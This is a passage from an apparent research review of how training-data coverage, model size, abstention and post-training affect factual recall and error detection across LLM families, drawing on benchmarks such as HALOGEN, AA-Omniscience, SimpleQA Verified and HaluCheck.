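Size-dependent mutual information (SMI) was tested on 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, using 12,671 facts with 20 wordings per question. The tests used R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for. For Pythia-12B, R² was 0.60 with the logarithm of the shared-document count, 0.853 with mutual information and 0.856 with SMI. With SMI, R² exceeded 0.7 for every model above 1 billion parameters.

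These figures describe averages over groups of facts with similar scores, which hide most of the variation between individual facts. For a single fact, the prediction for Pythia-12B typically missed by about 27 percentage points with SMI and 30 with the simple count. (These are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Jiang and colleagues report.)

The results also provide little evidence about the effect of model size. If MI is 0.5, going from 14 million to 176 billion parameters raises SMI only from 0.486 to 0.491. Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, so differences between the lines account for any real effect of size on accuracy.

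They give four examples that the simple count predicts badly:

| Sentence to complete | Answer | Paragraphs with the subject | Share that also mention the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Csepel SC is in | Budapest | 398 | 43% | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of | Estonia | 307 | 52% | 57.0% |
| The capital of Ohio is | Columbus | 11.9 million | 10% | 19.3% |
| Paris is located in | Europe | 20.9 million | 18% | 4.3% |

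Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to specificity, arguing that a rare name that mostly appears alongside one answer is easier to learn than a common name that appears alongside many. Some of these results probably have simpler explanations. A model is likely to complete "Paris is located in" with "France", which is true but is scored as wrong. It might also guess Budapest for any sports club with a Hungarian name.

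Even at the highest SMI scores, accuracy levelled off at 53 to 63% in the four models they plotted. They interpret this as evidence of a limit on what pretraining alone can retain, but ambiguous test sentences like the one about Paris may account for at least part of the plateau.

### Names and languages

Training data can cover a person well under one name and poorly under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for each subject, taken from the alternative titles that redirect to a Wikipedia article. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a footballer's sport wrong when the question used his article title, José García Castro, but right when it used his nickname,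 Pepillo II.

Models handled changes in spelling and punctuation well, alternative names less well, and initials such as "NYT" particularly badly. A fact-checking model may have the same weakness and miss an error about someone whose details it can otherwise recall, because the text uses an unfamiliar name.

For ten models with public training corpora, Nishida and colleagues also compared how often the corpus mentioned the person or thing under any name with how often it used the exact name in the question. Each count predicted accuracy to some extent even after they controlled for the other. When the question used the main Wikipedia title, only the total across all names mattered. Mentions under other names therefore seem to help recall, which supports counting all names together.

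The effects were small, however. Across all names, the partial correlations (the correlations after controlling for the other count) ranged from 0.04 to 0.15, so neither count explained more than about 2% of the remaining variation. The researchers also had to drop names that their entity linker never found in the corpus. This left about 14% of the cases, so the results don't cover the rarest names.

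In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how well an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages during training. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.95 after 30,000 of the 400,000 training steps and 0.93 late in training. Because a model either recalls a fact or doesn't, the probability must be an average over many facts, which makes the correlation higher than it would be for individual facts.

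A second test dealt with individual facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The resulting rules were right 60 to 84% of the time. The English rule, with a threshold of 108 documents, was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate.

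In the languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Greek and Arabic, nearly all the rule's mistakes were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are more common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. But many of the facts it recalled despite a low count were about continents and religions, which are easy to guess because there are few possible answers.

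### Errors despite the right fact in the corpus

Researchers can also start from a model's errors and search the corpus for their source. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, did this for samples of errors from a test of 14 models. They sorted the errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the corpus.
- **Type B:** the corpus contained the false fact, or something true that the model took out of context.
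- **Type C:** the corpus contained neither.

An error can be both type A and type B if the corpus contains both the correct and the false version of the fact. The proportion of each type depended heavily on the task. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the corpus (type A). When they described meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so type B errors were uncommon.

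The result was the opposite for software packages. Models often wrote programs that imported packages missing from the official Python index, and many of these names were in the corpora the researchers searched.

| Model | Corpus searched | Invented packages found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 38% (28 of 73) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 43% (23 of 53) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 45% (26 of 58) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 51% (31 of 61) |
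| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 60% (18 of 30) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 72% (21 of 29) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 42% (16 of 38) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 52% (13 of 25) |

OLMo is the only one of these models with disclosed training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched corpora that the models might have trained on, so the differences between rows are not evidence about the model families. A corpus can also contain one of the names without stating anything false. Some names came from programmers' private code, and others were parts of real packages or real packages that the index lists under another name. The models had copied real names into the wrong setting, and more text of the same kind would not necessarily prevent this.

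Type A errors, in which the model gets a fact wrong even though its training text contained the correct one, contradict the coverage explanation only if that explanation assumes one mention is enough. In the training experiments, models often needed many exposures to a fact, in varied wording, so a senator's university could be in the corpus and still appear too rarely for the model to learn it. The model might also have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. Sorting errors this way cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because it records whether a fact was present but not how often.

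### Counting word sequences

A simpler approach counts exact sequences of words instead of names. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether such counts can predict hallucinations. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens in RedPajama, an open corpus, and looked up every sequence of one to five tokens in the questions. They also counted sequences in the answers of two models trained on that corpus.

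Frequent wording in a question was only weakly associated with a correct answer. On questions without a supporting text, the AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model gave its own answer predicted correctness better on all three question sets.

Combining the two seemed to help most on the NQ-Open dataset, where a classifier's accuracy rose from 59% to 73%. But a simple cut-off on the model's probabilities had already reached 64%, and some of the gain was unrelated to facts. The counts helped to identify 57 bad outputs, and in the published examples of these, the model had only repeated the label that introduces each question.

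This is weak evidence against the coverage explanation, because the wording of a question is a poor measure of whether the corpus answers it. In NQ-Open, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences never appeared in the corpus, including ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". A corpus can contain a fact thousands of times in different words, or contain all of the question's words without the fact. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts ignore paraphrases and that their results don't establish causation.

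### What else frequency might measure

A model can also use frequency as a clue. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but OLMo 2's corpus mentions France about three times as often. A model that picks the name mentioned more often would wrongly choose France.

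Early in training, the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to choose whichever name appeared more often in its training data. The researchers tested it on nine comparisons, such as country area, asking both which item was larger and which was smaller, for a total of 18 tasks. At the first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more familiar name is usually wrong in those tasks, so the model was not using partial knowledge of the answers. Later in training, it began to choose by actual size when comparing country areas.

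Chan and colleagues also trained small models and found that the shortcut was much weaker when the training text mentioned all countries about equally often. With ordinary text, the shortcut weakened during training, but late in training the models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

Larger countries tend to appear more often in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mentions. A model that has learned no areas would therefore beat random guessing on questions about which country is larger if it picked the one mentioned more often, and it would do best where the difference in mentions is greatest. A checker that used the same shortcut would tend to accept false claims that the more often mentioned country is larger.

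Similar problems affect the other counts. A common answer is a good guess even when the model has learned nothing about the subject. Frequent facts also tend to appear in more wordings and alongside more related facts, so the counts cannot show whether repetition, variety or context improves recall. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that even an accurate count of shared documents misses some relevant text.

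Researchers could test the coverage explanation more directly by comparing two open model families trained on different corpora. They would pick facts that appear far more often in one corpus than in the other, then check whether the family trained on the first corpus recalls them better. Kandpal and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues had suitable models, but they analysed each model or family separately. Nobody outside the companies can run this test on commercial families, so researchers who compare those families, such as Smith and colleagues, have to estimate coverage indirectly.

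## Comparing how much model families know

Anyone can ask models from many families the same questions and compare their answers. The gaps in recall are large, but training text is only one possible cause.

### Asking 38 models for references

Smith and colleagues tested recall with scholarly references because a program can look them up. They chose six subjects, such as education and energy, and four topics within each, from broad to narrow. "Education" matches 5.9 million works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, while "School dropout prevention in rural areas" matches 32. They asked each of 38 models to list ten references on every topic and received 8,913 in total.

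An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, identifier (such as a DOI), authors, year and venue with the closest match. A field scores 1 if it matches, 0 if the service cannot confirm it and −1 if it conflicts with the catalogue, with part-credit for near matches. The reference's score is the weighted average of the fields it includes, with weights of 0.25 each for the title and identifier, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and venue. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. The researchers multiplied this score by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how relevant another model judged the reference to be, and called the product quality.

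Four people checked 288 of the references. SourceVerify agreed with 94% of their ratings, and every reference it accepted was real. (The paper's first author co-founded SourceVerify, so the agreement figures exclude that author's ratings.)

The models rarely declined to answer, so a family that does badly on this test does so because it recalls less. The prompt asked for a list and nothing else, the models supplied 98% of the references requested, and only one model refused a topic.

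### The effect of size and topic

Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, so the predicted quality is σ(−1.05), or 0.26. The table gives this result and three others.

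| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

On this curve, ten times as many works on a topic raise quality by about as much as doubling the model's size. A tenfold increase in size has the same effect as about 1,650 times as many works. A model with 405 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 780 works, while one with 70 billion needs about 220,000.

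Recall of rare topics therefore improves slowly with model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the model sizes they used to fit the curve.

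The researchers explain the shape of the curve with superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has independent directions for, so the facts interfere with each other. Frequent facts leave stronger traces, and larger networks have less interference. A model recalls a fact when the fact's trace stands out from the interference, which would explain why more text can make up for a smaller model. They offer this as motivation for the curve, not as a proof. Other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

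Across individual pairs of a model and a topic, size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of works accounts for a further 18%. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over all topics, size accounted for 79% of the variation among the 16 models, closer to the 91% that Li found on a different test.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as a first author on all 24 topics. Larger models recalled real papers, and these became more obscure as model size increased. The median real paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Papers with many citations appear in many bibliographies, so models should learn them first if repetition matters.

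### What the topic counts leave open

The number of works on a topic helps explain why a given model does better on some topics than on others, but it is the same for every model, so it cannot explain why one family beats another. The curve leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, which includes the effects of any difference between Meta's and Alibaba's training text and of everything else that distinguishes the two families.

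Even the effect of topic may not be entirely due to repetition, because a broad topic has more right answers. Thousands of well-known papers would be correct answers for "Health". Few works concern dropout prevention in rural schools, and a real paper about dropout in general may lose marks for relevance. The counts are also crude, because a search for "energy" finds abstracts that use the word in any sense. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* mixes the number of facts about a topic with how often text repeats each one.

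### Models of the same size from different families

Smith and colleagues found that Llama models lie above the common trend and that Gemma and Qwen models lie below it. The table compares the measured quality of ten models with the value that the curve predicts for their size, averaged over the 24 topics. (The predictions are calculated from the published coefficients.)

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Predicted | Measured |
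|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 405 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The widest gap between models of equal size is 0.27, between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, according to the paper's full list of scores, though its text gives a maximum of 0.23. By the curve, Llama 3.1 8B recalled as much as a typical model with 33 billion parameters, and Qwen3 8B as much as one with about 1 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did as well as a typical model nearly four times its size, which agrees with Li's estimate for Llama models of that size.

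More training text about these topics could contribute to the gap, but the curve suggests it is unlikely to be the only cause. To explain the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama's training text would need to cover every topic as if it had tens of thousands of times as many published works. Two large web corpora are unlikely to differ by that much.

The coverage explanation could still be right, because additional works on a topic mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones. Ten times as many works may repeat any single paper's title and authors only slightly more often. If so, the curve understates how much repetition helps, and a much smaller difference in the training text could account for the gap. We cannot determine from the data which reading is right.

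The table also shows that a model's family is a poor guide to how much it knows. Qwen's shortfall comes mostly from its smallest model, and Gemma 4 is on the trend although Gemma 3 was below it. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ by 0.16, which is more than the difference between many pairs of models from different families.

### Knowing and abstaining

Unlike the references test, most recall tests let a model decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis developed AA-Omniscience, whose prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. The original version contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly.

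The table gives results from November 2025. The Gemini 3 Pro results come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the rest come from Jackson and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
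| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro knew far more than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave more wrong answers, because it almost always guessed when it didn't know. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew the least of the five and gave the fewest wrong answers. Ranking these families from fewest falsehoods to most would nearly reverse their ranking by knowledge.

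In a later snapshot by Artificial Analysis, taken before Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a different model family led on each of three measures. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest index. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 57% and 55%, but their index scores of 20 and 33 imply that GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrongly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 22%.

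In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a version that leaves out questions most models already answered correctly. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. The model's index of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

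The Claude and Gemini families have therefore changed places since 2025, when Gemini led on knowledge and Claude on abstention. The next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose 1.7 billion parameters are too few to store much factual knowledge.

The Claude Fable scores include some answers from a weaker model, because Anthropic's safeguards pass certain requests to it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

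### How new versions change the scores

A model's hallucination rate can change greatly between versions while its knowledge barely changes. All the figures in the table come from the original AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rates for Gemini are approximate because they are calculated from rounded accuracy and index scores.

| Versions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | about 90% to 50% |
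| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | up 4 points | 92% to 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | up 7 points | 36% to 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% to 67.2% | 63.6% to 72.6% |

Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for the two Gemini models, so a difference in knowledge can hardly explain why the newer one gave about half as many wrong answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had made a similar improvement over its predecessor and also had slightly more knowledge.

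By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Claude Fable 5.1 also guessed more than Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis found that its additional right and wrong answers cancelled out, so its index did not change.

Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may be more accurate partly because they give facts that the older versions could have given but didn't. Such changes in how often a model answers make small differences in accuracy between families hard to interpret, especially if one family guesses and the other abstains.

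### When the test discourages "I don't know"

Models that often decline to answer can score low on a recall test even if they know the facts. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. Google developed it from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answers. In independent tests by the research group Epoch AI (*SimpleQA Verified*), Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku could therefore score at most 18% and Sonnet at most 36%, however much they knew.

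In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. It chose this wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. The models it retested had declined to answer an average of 15% of questions under the earlier prompt, and this fell to less than 1% under the new one. Epoch AI withdrew the scores obtained with the earlier prompt. Any ranking of model families based on those scores partly reflected how willing the models were to guess.

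The same problem probably affects the recall part of Google's FACTS tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Claude Opus 4.5 knew little more than half as much as GPT-5.

The order reversed on the references test, where models had to produce an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a quality of 0.81 and GPT-5 had 0.76, and Claude's references matched real publications more closely than those of any other model that Smith and colleagues tested. The two tests do not strictly contradict each other, because Opus 4.6 is a newer version and scholarly references are only one kind of fact. But the 25-point gap was probably due in large part to abstention, since it reversed when models had to answer.

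Gemini's advance on these tests looks more like a real gain in knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, while errors on the FACTS recall test fell by 35%. Google created both tests, but Gemini 3 Pro was also well ahead on accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Both models had an 88% hallucination rate on that test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore already guessing nearly always, so Gemini 3 Pro could not have gained much by guessing more.

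The choice of test questions can also favour some model families. OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that were hard for GPT-4, and later filtering used versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Removing the questions that a model gets right lowers its score, and probably the scores of related models trained on similar text, so families not used in the filtering may look better than they are. A model may also have been trained on the test questions, as Epoch AI suspects of Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

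### Testing size, post-training and reasoning

Among models whose size is public, larger ones usually know more. Artificial Analysis reports a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and infers from it that Claude Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. The inference is reasonable, but it can't be used as evidence that size explains Fable's knowledge, because the size estimate is based on the knowledge score. Some independent information about size is available for a few closed models. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, and it was the most accurate model when Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience.

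Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total number of parameters seems to matter more for recall than the number used per token. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. On the references test, Scout scored 0.21 and Maverick scored 0.61.

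Yet size leaves much of the variation in these models' scores unexplained too. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 0.57, while the smaller Qwen3.5 (397 billion) scored 0.67 and DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) scored 0.75. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion, scored only 0.14, about half the score of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did well on broad tests of reasoning, coding and science but poorly on their knowledge index, so general ability does not explain its low score.

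Post-training can change recall as well as caution. Smith and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model and as a fine-tuned version called Hermes. The two share the same pretraining, but Hermes scored 0.70 and the base model 0.64. One possible reason is that a base model is worse at following the instruction to list relevant references. The difference is about a quarter of the gap between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, so post-training could explain part of such a gap, and more drastic post-training might explain more.

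Reasoning did not help consistently. Three Qwen3 models took the references test with and without it:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The reasoning versions also used their own default settings for selecting each word, so reasoning itself may not have caused the decline in the two larger models. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, also scored lower than DeepSeek V3, which is the same size. These results don't suggest that a family recalls more references because it reasons more. Reasoning raised scores by at most 0.05, much less than the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B when neither used reasoning.

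### What remains for the training text

Some differences in recall remain after accounting for model size and abstention, and training text could explain them. If it does, different families should lead on different subjects, as they did in Yandex's comparison. The leaders also varied by subject when AA-Omniscience launched, with Claude 4.1 Opus having the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

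However, the index also depends on caution, and a model may be more cautious about medicine than about business, which weakens the evidence. The leading models also had similar scores. With an average of 1,000 questions per subject area, chance alone could move a model's index by about 3 points, so some of the leads may not be real. Comparing accuracy by subject, with every model required to answer every question, would be a better test.

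Knowing how much text each developer used would be of limited help in comparing how much model families know, because a token count includes everything from legal judgments to spam. Junk text can reduce how many facts a model stores, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so a family with twice as many training tokens could know less. Filtering could help by removing junk or do harm by removing facts, as Yandex's filters did.

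Text written by other models raises a similar problem. If a developer replaces web pages with generated exercises in mathematics and programming, its models might reason better but know fewer obscure facts, because such exercises rarely mention them. Generated text that restates facts from many documents could instead improve recall. A low recall score is therefore not enough to determine which kind of text a developer used. The weak result for gpt-oss-120b could come from a corpus with few scholarly references, but it could also come from a problem in post-training or from the small share of its parameters (5.1 billion) that it uses for each token.

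Comparing models within one family may be a better way to look for the effect of training text. In an informal experiment, a member of an online forum found that accuracy on an obscure recall test roughly halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and suggested that the newer model might have a different base. Another member thought GPT-5.2 was refusing more often, but the experimenter replied that refusals had not risen enough to explain the drop. This is one test on a narrow subject, and a smaller model or different post-training could also explain the result. Researchers could test both models on many subjects, requiring an answer to every question. A loss confined to a few subjects would suggest that OpenAI had changed the training text, while a similar loss on every obscure subject would fit a smaller model better.

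## Do models that know more catch more errors?

If checking depends on recall, model families that recall more facts should also find more errors in text that others wrote. Most of the evidence comes from testing a set of models on both abilities and comparing the scores.

### Planting errors in real passages

The broadest comparison of families is HaluCheck, the source of the passage about the professor moved to McGill. Qiu and colleagues built it from Wikipedia passages and from questions with known answers. Three language models, one each from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families, changed selected details. They gave people and organisations attributes that belong to others, altered numbers and dates, or added plausible inventions. The changes come in three degrees:

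- **Obvious:** Red Axes, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv, becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik.
- **Moderate:** The Indian actress Tina Datta, known for Hindi television, becomes a Bangladeshi actress known for Marathi television.
- **Subtle:** The date of a popular song moves from 1941 to 1942, and a run of 29 weeks shrinks to 28.

The researchers kept an altered passage only if all three models rated it highly. When they inspected a sample by hand, about 98% of the changes were genuine errors. The test has equal numbers of altered and original passages, but never both versions of the same passage. A model labels each passage as containing an error, free of errors or uncertain, without consulting outside sources. If it reports an error, it must also quote the wrong words and correct them.

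Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models: five from Qwen, two each from Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama, and Tencent's HY3-Preview. The table shows ten of them. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point in detection accuracy. The location score is an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's quoted errors that are real with the share of planted errors the model found.

| Model | Detection, English | Location, English | Location, Chinese |
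|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 42.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 25.3% | 19.2% |
| HY3-Preview | 62.2% | 36.9% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.8% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 25.4% | 23.5% |

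The Gemini models lead by a wide margin, and the two smallest models barely beat guessing. Planted errors might differ from those that models make on their own, so the researchers also tested all 14 models on 400 texts from collections of naturally occurring errors. Accuracy on the two tests correlated at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese, so the ranking does not seem to depend on how the errors arose.

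### Converting detection scores into knowledge

The two families in the birthday example guessed whenever they lacked a date, and the same assumption gives a formula for interpreting these percentages. Suppose a checker knows a share *k* of the facts in a balanced test and flags a share *q* of the remaining statements regardless of whether they are true. Then

catch rate = *k* + (1 − *k*)*q*

false-alarm rate = (1 − *k*)*q*

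accuracy = ½[catch rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)] = (1 + *k*)/2

The *q* cancels out, so accuracy doesn't depend on how readily the checker objects. HaluCheck's half-point for "uncertain" doesn't change the result either, because a guess also earns half a point on average. Solving for *k* gives *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 70% of the knowledge the English test requires, Gemini 3 Flash 63%, GPT-5.4 43%, Llama 3.3 70B 27% and Qwen3 235B 24%.

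These numbers are not estimates of recall, because real checkers violate the formula's assumptions. Many have partial knowledge. A model that knows only the month of someone's birthday can name the date one time in 30, but it can reject any date in another month. It would score 96% as a checker against random false dates, and the formula would imply that it knows 92% of the birthdays.

Some errors are also implausible enough for a model to detect without knowing the particular fact. Obvious errors should therefore be the easiest to catch, and on average the models did flag more of the obviously altered passages (88%) than of the subtly (82%) or moderately (77%) altered ones. One possible reason the rate was higher for subtle alterations than for moderate ones is that some subtly altered passages also contain an invented detail, which gives the model something else to detect.

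Passages that contain several facts can also distort the estimate. Suppose a checker knows 30% of facts and a passage contains four altered ones. The chance that it knows at least one of the four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If it accepts every passage in which it recognises no error, it scores 88%, and the formula puts its knowledge at 76% instead of 30%. False alarms on original passages can lower the estimate. A checker that wrongly disputes 5% of true statements will flag 40% of error-free passages with ten statements each.

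The formula also assumes that a checker is never confidently wrong. But even GPT-5 Mini, which often abstained on the English passages, got about 16% of its definite verdicts wrong. False information lowers accuracy more than missing information does, because it makes the checker do worse than guessing. For these reasons, the formula is more useful for comparing models on the same passages than for measuring any one model's knowledge.

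### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A model can have a low catch rate because it has low sensitivity or because it has a high threshold for flagging errors (often called response bias). If the threshold is high, the catch rate can greatly understate the model's ability to detect errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had models judge feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students and found that they accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

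The threshold also depends on the wording of the request. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were AI-written and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. Thresholds moved by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by only 0.14. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three models had to tell correct from incorrect facts. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both the threshold and sensitivity. A model family's catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of what it knows.

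One result seems to show that reasoning helps models use what they know. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models paraphrase 26,803 factual sentences and then falsify each paraphrase by changing one item, such as making the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey Irish. The same model then judged whether each version was true. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step.

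The false-alarm rates and the last three rows below are calculated from the published figures.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Share known, by the guessing model | 18% | 47% |

By the signal-detection measure, reasoning made the model somewhat better at telling true from false and greatly lowered its threshold for flagging statements as false. The lower threshold alone would have raised the catch rate to about 50%, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. The guessing model attributes more improvement to reasoning because it counts the whole increase in the gap between the catch and false-alarm rates as knowledge the checker can use. The two disagree because signal detection treats statements as more or less believable, whereas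 the guessing model treats each fact as either known or unknown. One pair of rates per condition isn't enough to tell which is right. Llama 3.1 70B improved more clearly. With reasoning, its catch rate rose from 52% to 69%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 85% to 89%.

Kadotani and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on how well known a fact is. They sorted the sentences into 20 groups by the combined Wikipedia page views of the two names in each fact. With reasoning, GPT-3.5's catch rate rose with popularity (rank correlation 0.57). This fits the coverage explanation, because popular subjects tend to appear more often in training text. But the correlation uses only the catch rate, so the model might also have flagged more true sentences about popular subjects.

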